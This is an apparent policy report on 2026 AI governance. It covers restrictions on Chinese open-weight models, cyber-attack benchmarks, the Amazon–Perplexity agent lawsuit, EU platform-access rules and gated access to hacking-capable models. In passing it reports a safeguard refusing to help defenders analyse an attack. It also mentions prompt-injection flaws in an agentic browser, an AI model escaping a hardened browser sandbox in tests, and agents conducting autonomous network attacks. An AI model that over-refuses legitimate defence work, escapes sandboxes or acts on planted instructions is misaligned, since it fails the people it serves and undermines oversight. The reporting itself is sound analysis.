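By mid-October the United States had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist. Congress was working on narrower restrictions, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models that others had substantially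 derived from them.

An American start-up that had adapted Kimi for its own product could lose its government customers under either measure, even if the product was harmless. Both measures depend on a model's origin rather than its capabilities. Origin can matter for spying or hidden instructions, but it is a poor guide to whether a model helps with cyberattacks. Zhou expects some contractors to avoid Chinese models altogether as a precaution.

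Two of Amodei's three proposals have advanced faster than the third, compulsory testing, which is not yet law. In October Anthropic described new defences against distillation, which it said had cut the usable reasoning that copiers could extract by 90 to 99%. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Z.ai's next flagship model was late, partly because of the defences, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. This order doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives, since the company controls its own defences but not Congress. Still, Chinese open-weight developers have already suffered setbacks, while closed American laboratories don't yet face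 the testing rule that was supposed to apply to everyone.

Beijing may restrict open weights before Washington does. On 16 October China proposed export licences for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models that rank among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the compute threshold, but four, including K3, exceed the size threshold. The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, so companies have an incentive to publish before it takes effect. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the consultation was still open. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the controls would not cover hosted access from abroad. Foreign customers could then use Chinese models on the same terms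 as closed American ones.

### How far behind open models are

Open models now trail closed ones by months rather than years, which leaves the world less time to prepare for a dangerous capability before anyone can download it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a UK AISI estimate that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In September, Mozilla put the general gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware.

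The July assessment of K3 compared specific skills. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Another simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test in July 2026 | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
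| Network attack, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards never triggered a refusal. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, badly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

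Three months later, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, almost the average of the leading American models in July, even though the company had filtered out hacking data. The comparison is rough because different testers may have used different settings. The best closed models had also improved, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the same table. On ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% and Astra 42.4%. A single figure for the lag omits these differences. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window" before today's leading cyber capabilities may be available without the same safeguards.

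These tests measure what a model can do when asked, not how often criminals use it. Known cases of misuse would be a poor guide to criminal use, because the developer of a closed model can find abuse in its logs and publish it, while abuse of a downloaded model may never be discovered. The best-documented attack by autonomous agents, on Hugging Face, involved closed models, but it could be documented because OpenAI had the records.

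### Do open weights help defenders?

The Hugging Face attack is also the best evidence for the open letter's claim about defence. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. The model's safeguards could not identify Hugging Face as the victim, so the company switched to GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

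This shows that a closed model's refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help. It doesn't establish the signatories' claim that defenders need open models as powerful as the attackers' models. GLM-5.2 was the weakest model in the July comparison, while OpenAI's agents were among the strongest hackers anyone had tested. Reading logs and tracing an intruder takes different skills from breaking into a browser. A rule that stopped only the release of the most dangerous models could have left Hugging Face with the model it used. A closed laboratory could also help by giving verified security teams a version with fewer refusals, but the laboratory would then decide who counts as a defender.

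Amodei's strongest counterexample is biology. If a model helped someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, the attack might take little time, while developing and distributing protection would take years. Software companies can write a fix in days, though many customers are slow to install it. The claim that openness helps defenders is therefore more plausible for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, and one policy for both would probably be a mistake.

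The competition argument is stronger than the defence argument. Open models give start-ups that build agents an alternative to the few closed suppliers. Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle, told Politico that losing Chinese open models would make hundreds of companies shut down immediately and "would be great for Anthropic". Doshi has a stake in the outcome and was guessing, but Moonshot does charge a third less for K3.1 Pro than it did for K3. Customers who dislike the price can also move to another host and keep the same model, which customers of closed models cannot do. Very large open models still need powerful computers, so some of the start-ups' dependence shifts to cloud companies and Nvidia.

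### Would the same test treat open and closed models equally?

Amodei wants identical testing for open and closed models. The outcome would depend heavily on which version of a closed model the testers examined. In July the two institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. Under a limit based on those results, the closed models would have failed before K3. If the testers had left the safeguards on, as in the products people buy, the closed models might have passed and K3 might have failed.

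The fairest approach is to test each model in the form an attacker could get. For a closed model, skilled testers would try to get around its filters, and they would also check how well the company protects the weights from theft. For an open model, testers would remove the refusals first. The same model could pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. The rule would then fall harder on open releases because they carry an extra risk.

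A closed developer that failed could add a filter and take the test again within weeks, while an open developer might have to retrain the model without the dangerous material or sell it only as a hosted service.

A regulator that can withdraw a hosted model can also afford to take more chances with it. Suppose a release is acceptable when

B > p × h × t

where B is its benefit, p the chance that it proves dangerous after passing the test, h the harm per month and t the number of months the harm lasts. Let B be $100 million, p 1% and h $1 billion. If the regulator withdraws a hosted model after one month, the expected harm is $10 million and the release is acceptable. If a downloaded model stays in use for 24 months, the expected harm is $240 million and it isn't.

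But if another developer would publish an equally capable model five months later anyway, the release adds only five months of harm, or $50 million, and becomes acceptable again. Much of the dispute is about whether regulators should count the harm this way. The lag figures make this reasonable at least sometimes, but every developer can point to the next one, and a regulator that always accepted the argument would never block a release. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so the standard would allow Moonshot to publish a model almost as good at hacking as the best closed one, without the closed model's filters.

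Anthropic's June framework sets thresholds that combine compute with revenue or research spending, and Moonshot may fall below the financial limits. Anthropic eventually wants to move to thresholds based on capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A capability threshold would be more likely to cover a model like K3, but an American agency could not easily enforce it against a Beijing company. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. Without China's agreement, the rule would mainly restrict American companies that publish open weights, and their customers could turn to untested Chinese models.

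Regulators could avoid some of the extra burden on open developers. They could publish the limits before training starts, run the tests at public expense and set a deadline for the result, since a small developer can't wait indefinitely to release its only product. If a model fails the tests for release as a download, they could still let the developer offer it as a hosted service. The developer would keep its income, but its customers would lose the independence that made them want open weights.

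## Platforms that block other firms' agents on security grounds

A start-up that runs an open-weight model on its own computers no longer depends on an AI laboratory, but its agent still needs access to the shops, phones and messaging apps its customers use. The companies that own these often sell agents too. Amazon, for example, runs an online shop, holds its customers' addresses and card details, sells the advertising on its pages, and offers its own shopping agents. It can block a rival's agent and promote its own to the same customer.

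Amazon has a real security reason to be careful, because an agent inside a customer's account can usually do whatever the customer can, such as sending a parcel to a new address.

Amazon also has money at stake. PPC Land (2026), citing a legal brief by the AI company Perplexity, reports that Amazon's advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 22% in a year. An agent that goes straight to a product skips the sponsored listings. If outside agents handled 5% of shopping and advertising revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $0.9 billion a quarter, though this somewhat overstates the loss because some of its advertising appears outside its shop. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which reached more than 300 million users in 2025 and brought in extra sales at a rate of nearly $12 billion a year.

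### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity launched its Comet browser in July 2025 for subscribers who paid $200 a month, and made it free in October. Comet uses the same open-source engine as Google's Chrome. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can search for goods on Amazon and buy them when the customer asks.

Amazon first complained to Perplexity in November 2024, about an earlier feature that bought goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. In August 2025 it objected that Comet gave websites the same identifying text as Chrome, which made the Assistant look like a human shopper. Amazon set up a technical block that month, and alleges in its lawsuit that Perplexity within a day released an update that bypassed it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, and sued on 4 November.

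Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. The federal law required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon met the last condition by counting the hours its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

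On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the appeals court held that users' permission was not enough for a company to keep using Facebook on their behalf after Facebook had told it to stop. Chesney's order barred Comet's agents only from the password-protected parts of Amazon, and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had collected there (PPC Land, 2026). At the hearing she said that people ought to be allowed to use such assistants, but that she was "kind of stuck" with such a broad statute.

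The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order banning Perplexity's AI shopping bots from Amazon on the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the customer is the one who enters

On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges threw the injunction out. Their decision depended on how Comet works, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out in detail:

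1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, as Amazon's own expert had conceded. The judges read "access" as entering a computer system. The law punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and they took "whoever" to mean a person or a company. They treated the Assistant as a tool, so it could not be the one who entered. Perplexity received pictures and sent instructions, which the judges did not count as entering either, leaving the customer as the one who had entered.

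The judges also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the case. Power's own systems had caused messages to appear directly on Facebook, and the court there assumed with little discussion that this counted as access. The law firm Ropes & Gray compares Comet with a browser extension in a later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does more than that extension, but neither developer's servers contacted the website.

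The statute's wording applies to both lawsuits and criminal prosecutions, and American courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that, on Amazon's reading, a shopper could commit a crime by helping Perplexity access her own account. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading, so Amazon's opponents included groups that don't sell agents.

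The court's reasoning is convincing as an interpretation of a hacking law, but it doesn't match the security risk very well. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers while the customer watched from her phone, the agent could buy the same kettle and see the same account details, but Perplexity's servers would be contacting Amazon's. That version might break the law, because the court expressly limited its ruling to how the evidence showed the Assistant working. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other firms' websites. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents on customers' computers. That isn't obviously safer, since an agent that goes wrong there may be able to reach whatever else the customer has open.

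### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. In the August opinion, Judge Milan Smith had written that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

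The judges noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, which has worked for other websites. The data company hiQ won an important ruling under the hacking law in a dispute over its copying of public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

Amazon's position is weaker because, as it has acknowledged, its conditions of use bind its customers and not Perplexity. To enforce them directly, Amazon would have to act against its own customers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether those customers could now face lawsuits. He is torn about the broader policy. Ordinary browsing would become risky if every website could make its access rules legally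 binding, but he also sees a case for the law to respect Amazon's clear statement that it did not want these agents.

In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed some of the new claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on which computer contacts Amazon, so the result could be different if the Assistant works differently on phones.

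Amazon doesn't need a court to block an agent that it can detect. On 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from its Muse assistant, customers who sent Muse to Amazon's site began to see a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit's decision protects Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit but gives it no right to use Amazon's site. Meta can survive losing one shop, but Perplexity told the appeals court that a ban from the largest online retailer would cripple its Comet browser in its most important use, and that customers who left for another browser would be unlikely to return even if Perplexity won the case.

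### The security case and the advertising case

Amazon's complaint cites real weaknesses in Comet. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed several prompt-injection flaws in October 2025, and another analysis found Comet up to 85% more vulnerable to phishing and web attacks than Chrome. Comet also sends images of the customer's account pages to Perplexity.

Perplexity replies that it encrypts the images, deletes them within 30 days, and receives only what the customer can see on her own screen. The Assistant can't log in by itself, and the customer must authorise each purchase. Perplexity also says Amazon produced no evidence that any customer had complained. The appeals judges weren't persuaded by Amazon's security concerns, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. They also thought Amazon's other claim of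 harm, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, was weak and abstract. They were judging early evidence, and a trial could bring out more.

On 27 November, two Comet users sued Perplexity, alleging that it collected the address of every page they visited even after they had switched the collection off. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that one of them had used Comet for online banking. The allegation is unproven and does not concern purchases on Amazon, but if it is true, Amazon has more reason to doubt what Perplexity says about screenshots.

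The evidence for the advertising motive comes mostly from Perplexity. Its brief refers to internal complaints at Amazon that advertisers don't pay to show ads to "automated agents". In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity calls the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Amazon's objections to Muse partly support this view. Amazon raises security concerns, saying that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, but it also has a commercial complaint, that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

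Perplexity has commercial plans as well. In late 2024 Srinivas described a future in which merchants would compete in the background for agents' attention and people would never see an advertisement. Perplexity abandoned its advertising tests in early 2026, but another agent developer could still take over the business of deciding which products shoppers notice.

### Letting an agent in with fewer powers

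The documented flaws justify precautions against Comet, even though no known attack has used it to steal from an Amazon customer. Blocking Comet on Amazon would protect a customer's Amazon account from these flaws, but not her bank or email account, which she can still open in Comet.

Amazon does not consistently apply its objections to its own agent. Its Buy for Me tool uses an agent to buy goods from other retailers' websites. Perplexity says in its brief that the tool often does so without the retailer's knowledge, and that it listed Perplexity's own merchandise without permission. Since March 2026, Amazon's policy for sellers has required outside agents to identify themselves when they use Amazon's services. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and by that standard Buy for Me should ask retailers first.

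Amazon could reduce most of the risk without a complete ban by giving agents limited permission, as many websites already do for outside apps. The agent would send the customer to Amazon's login page, where she would sign in and choose what it may do, such as search, fill a basket and spend up to $60. Amazon would then give the agent a digital token that worked only for those actions. The agent would never hold her password, and if planted text led it to try to change her delivery address, Amazon would block the change. Amazon could also cancel one agent's token without affecting any others. Walmart's new terms for agents follow a similar approach.

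An attacker could still trick the agent into buying the wrong kettle within the limit. Amazon would also have to build the system and could use the terms to favour its own agents, for instance by approving outside ones slowly.

Limited permission also requires agents to identify themselves, and Perplexity declined to give Comet an identifying label. Perplexity argues that no law requires one, that other browsers send much the same text as Chrome, and that Amazon wanted the label so that it could block the Assistant. The last point is probably right, given what happened next. But while Comet looks like Chrome, Amazon can't offer it limited access even if it wants to. A reasonable settlement would require Perplexity to sign its requests and Amazon to publish the conditions under which it would admit an agent that did so, but neither company has much reason to act first.

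### The French inquiry

In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence published Opinion 26-A-05 on the market for AI agents, which considers both the risk that dominant online shops shut agents out and the risk that shops come to depend on agents. AI agents account for less than 5% of visits to French online shops, and the Autorité expects that share to reach 20–25% by 2030. A shop also loses information about its customer's behaviour when an agent makes the purchase. Amazon may therefore be resisting agents partly to protect itself against a future gatekeeper.

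*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes retailers as facing agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The French authority's test of how agents choose among shops gives some idea of where that traffic might go. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, officials put 350 questions from would-be buyers, and 200 follow-ups about completing the purchase, to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs. The questions covered electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. The officials recorded which websites each model visited and which it cited, and PPC Land reports the results.

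| Model and website | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT visited Reddit (finding a product) | 87.4% |
| ChatGPT cited Reddit (finding a product) | 1.0% |
| Gemini visited YouTube (finding a product) | 19.4% |
| Gemini used Idealo, a price-comparison site (completing a purchase) | 87.0% |
| Gemini used Cdiscount, a French retailer (completing a purchase) | 62.5% |

A shopper who read only the citations would have had little idea that Reddit had helped shape ChatGPT's advice. The Autorité warned that the tests were not statistically significant and covered only a single moment. Officials also used the APIs rather than the consumer apps, which may behave differently.

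The combined share of more than 84% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a worldwide figure for May 2026 from the market research firm Sensor Tower. For France, the opinion cites a separate count of 21.6 million visitors to ChatGPT in September 2025. The 84% covers services that many people use mainly to ask questions, so it is only a rough guide to which firms will dominate shopping or other tasks that agents carry out alone.

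The Autorité's more relevant finding for platform blocks is that growing is harder than starting. The opinion cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that a complex task costs an agent's developer $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with four cents for a single chatbot answer in 2023. A start-up that charged $20 a month would spend the whole fee on about 17 such tasks. A firm with these costs needs many customers quickly, and losing access to a major shop or phone system makes customers harder to find.

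The opinion contains six recommendations:

1. Authorities should enforce existing law fully, try non-binding guidance before new rules, and make any new rules at EU level.
2. Competition authorities should watch large firms' investments in agent developers, whether users can really choose a rival to the built-in agent, and how agents rank what they recommend.
3. Regulators should ensure fair access to the cloud marketplaces that distribute models and agents.
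4. Users should be able to compare agents and make informed choices.
5. Large integrated firms should let outside agents connect to their services, and users should be able to move their data to another agent.
6. Firms should develop the standards for agent shopping openly, with as much openness as security and reliability allow.

The opinion's recommendations are not binding, and the Autorité did not examine whether any company had broken competition law. The fifth recommendation counts against a complete block like Amazon's, and the sixth lets a platform raise security concerns, but neither specifies who decides whether those concerns are genuine.

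Standards could make blocks harder to justify by giving shops an official way to let agents in. Google launched one, the Universal Commerce Protocol, in January 2026, and Amazon and Meta have since joined the council that steers it. But a scan of more than three million websites in May found only 26 that had adopted it.

### Android and rival assistants

The European Commission has more power over phones than the French authority has over shops. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other firms the same access to Android's features as its own services have. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI, with a six-month deadline. Google's Gemini is built into many phones, so it can respond to a spoken command or read what is on the screen. Assistants that customers install themselves have had more difficulty doing this.

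Google replied that Android was already open, and that new rules driven by competitors' complaints would harm users' privacy and security. The objection has substance, because an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons in other apps could see private messages and one-time codes from banks, and a planted instruction could make it act on them. Opponents of compulsory access add that giving more companies such deep access makes it more likely that one of them will be careless or malicious.

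Gemini is exposed to prompt injection too, so that risk alone can't justify giving access only to Gemini. Google can fairly say that it knows how its own assistant handles the data and cannot inspect other firms' assistants. That is a reason to check outside assistants before giving them access, but not to exclude them.

The Commission's July decision largely takes this approach, with eligibility conditions that also bind Google's own services. It gives a better answer than anything in the American litigation to whether the platform applies its rules to itself. Small firms could still be at a disadvantage if Google writes conditions that Gemini already meets but that a start-up would need a year to meet.

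Several narrower safeguards are possible. The phone could ask the user to grant each permission separately and show a signal whenever an assistant is reading the screen. Android already lets a banking app block screenshots, and the same setting could keep every assistant, including Gemini, from reading the app's screens. An independent laboratory could check applicants so that Google would not be judging its rivals.

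The duty covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not online shops. It would not force Amazon to admit Comet or Muse in Europe.

### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Meta gave a different reason for keeping competitors out of WhatsApp. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar companies whose main product was an AI chatbot from the WhatsApp Business API, which firms use to exchange messages with their customers. Meta said the API was for customer service and the chatbots were straining systems it had not designed for them. The rule took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only general assistant in the app.

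Meta's argument was about capacity rather than attackers or dangerous agents. It is easier to check than a security claim because Meta has the traffic figures and could show them to a regulator. Removing the chatbots would have reduced the load, but Meta kept Meta AI, which also answers people on WhatsApp.

Under pressure from the Commission, Meta replaced the ban with a fee. In April the Commission found that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. For example, if Meta charged five cents per reply and a chatbot sent one user 20 replies a day, the developer would pay $30 a month for that user, more than many AI subscriptions bring in. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while its investigation continues. Teresa Ribera, who leads the EU's competition policy, said that in fast-moving markets competition can disappear long before a final decision.

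Meta could have protected its systems by limiting how many messages each chatbot may send per minute or by charging the cost of carrying them, and it could have applied the same limits and charges to Meta AI. The Commission could also have checked a cost-based fee, since Meta would have had to show what a message costs it.

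## Developers that limit access to their own models on safety grounds

A platform can block a rival's agent from its services, and a developer can hinder one earlier by refusing to sell the model it would run on or by selling a weaker version. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that one of its new models was too good at breaking into software to release without limits, and made the model's full abilities available only to organisations it had approved.

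A developer can offer different levels of access to a single model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, but programs called classifiers check requests for dangerous content. If a customer asks Fable to write an exploit, the classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An approved security team can apply for Mythos, which has looser limits.

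The argument for giving software makers a model first is that they can fix many of the flaws it finds before attackers find them. Suppose a model can find a thousand unknown flaws in common software within a week. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can use the flaws at once, while the software's makers still have to check each one, write a fix and persuade people to install it. But the makers of the most widely used software are mostly very large companies, so the companies chosen for early access to protect the public can be much the same as the developer's best customers, while their smaller competitors have to wait.

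### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members of the project could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and agreed to share with one another what they learned, as far as they could.

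Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million each if shared equally. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Open-source groups received $4 million in cash, and maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme. The announcement included no comparable route for ordinary small software companies.

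Small firms still benefited, because a fix to shared code protects everyone who uses it. Mythos Preview found a way to take complete control of a machine running Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and the maintainers patched the flaws. This protection doesn't extend to code that firms don't share. Perplexity's Comet would get Google's fixes to the engine it shares with Chrome, but Google would not be looking for flaws in Comet's Assistant.

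Anthropic widened access in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more | 56 |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to disable the newer Mythos 5 for all customers | 66 |
| 21 August | Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can scan their code with Mythos 5 | 136 |
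| 6 October | Security teams and individuals can apply for Mythos 5.1 | 182 |

The June group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also admitted. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to decide whom to protect first, but it favours firms with many users. Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the 200 or so members were at most 0.1% of them.

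Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Some of the delay was therefore outside Anthropic's control.

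Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the October rules, which divide access into three tiers. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The middle tier is open only to organisations and covers authorised test attacks by a company's own security team or a specialist testing firm. In every tier, work for clients needs separate approval. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier. Mythos 5.2 also costs 68% less per token than Mythos Preview did.

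### When the developer sells security products too

Anthropic has a product in this market, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security firms fell 5% to 11% after news of Mythos leaked, because investors feared that such models would reduce demand for the firms' products.

Claude Security began using Mythos 5 on 21 August, when other companies' security tools did not yet have access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described integrations with those tools as "coming soon". In the sign-up form, *Build on Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it would follow up if an offering "looks like a fit", but did not define a fit.

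Anthropic's safety reason for controlling these products is that misuse is most likely when someone can prompt the model directly. A tool that returns only a list of flaws and repairs is much less useful to an attacker. Outside firms can currently sell such tools after a separate approval, but not products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, follows the same restriction. Anthropic's head start is harder to justify on safety grounds, unless outside firms' tools needed checks that Anthropic had already done on its own tool.

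### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI at first gave access more openly than Anthropic. In April, according to TestingCatalog, it extended its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered them a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. People could join by proving their identity, without waiting for an invitation. That version of GPT-5.4 may have been less dangerous than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so OpenAI's approach doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have done the same.

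OpenAI became more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. In tests by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It refused 91.5% of test requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version has further filters for attempts that the model doesn't refuse.

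OpenAI released Astra to the public with these safeguards and gave a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, which OpenAI declined to name, and that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI chose the companies that most needed protection or those most likely to become large customers.

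The September plan was to widen access through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's security programme, but by 30 November this had happened only in part. Under OpenAI's published access rules, Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has approval for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red in every case, though Blue loosens the limits on less capable models such as GPT-6 Sol.

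Paying more doesn't guarantee admission. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the planned use and its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A small firm might struggle with the last criterion, since a company that protects thousands of clients can claim a larger effect. Approved users may not build Daybreak into products for their own customers. Firms that want to do so must join a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

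### Could Glasswing be an illegal agreement?

In April, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing could breach Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. She worries that dozens of powerful firms are exchanging technical information in private, and that this could lead them to act alike in ways that harm firms outside the group.

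Singh also argues that Glasswing could amount to a joint refusal to deal, in which several firms together deny outsiders something they need. Google could repair its products while smaller rivals waited, so its products would be safer than theirs when the model became public. CrowdStrike was a member, but smaller security firms were not. Singh found the admission criteria unclear, since Meta and Oracle were missing. She notes that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm it feared never occurred.

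The joint-refusal argument depends on who chose Glasswing's members. According to Anthropic's announcements, Anthropic did, and Singh offers no evidence that Google or Microsoft had a say. If they only accepted an offer, Glasswing looks more like a supplier picking its customers than competitors organising a boycott. Her browser example is also less convincing because Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Chrome, says it has worked with Anthropic all year to find flaws in Firefox.

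Willison, a developer outside the group, thought a head start for defenders might be warranted, but called the lack of general access bad news for people like himself. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets, has asked the antitrust agencies to presume that genuine joint research on AI helps competition if it is limited to activities such as testing and validation. This presumption would fit an exchange about software flaws better than one about products or prices, although Mercatus was not replying to Singh.

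Singh's remedy would impose little burden. A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department answered such requests quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. A letter could have set limits on what Glasswing's members exchanged and how long the model stayed exclusive, without delaying the defensive work for long.

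### Why a firm may usually choose its customers

If Anthropic alone decided who got access, an excluded firm would have to rely on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a firm to monopolise a market by improper means. American courts rarely use it to make even a monopolist do business with another firm, partly because firms that had to share whatever they built would have less reason to build it. A judge who ordered a sale would also have to set the price and supervise the relationship afterwards.

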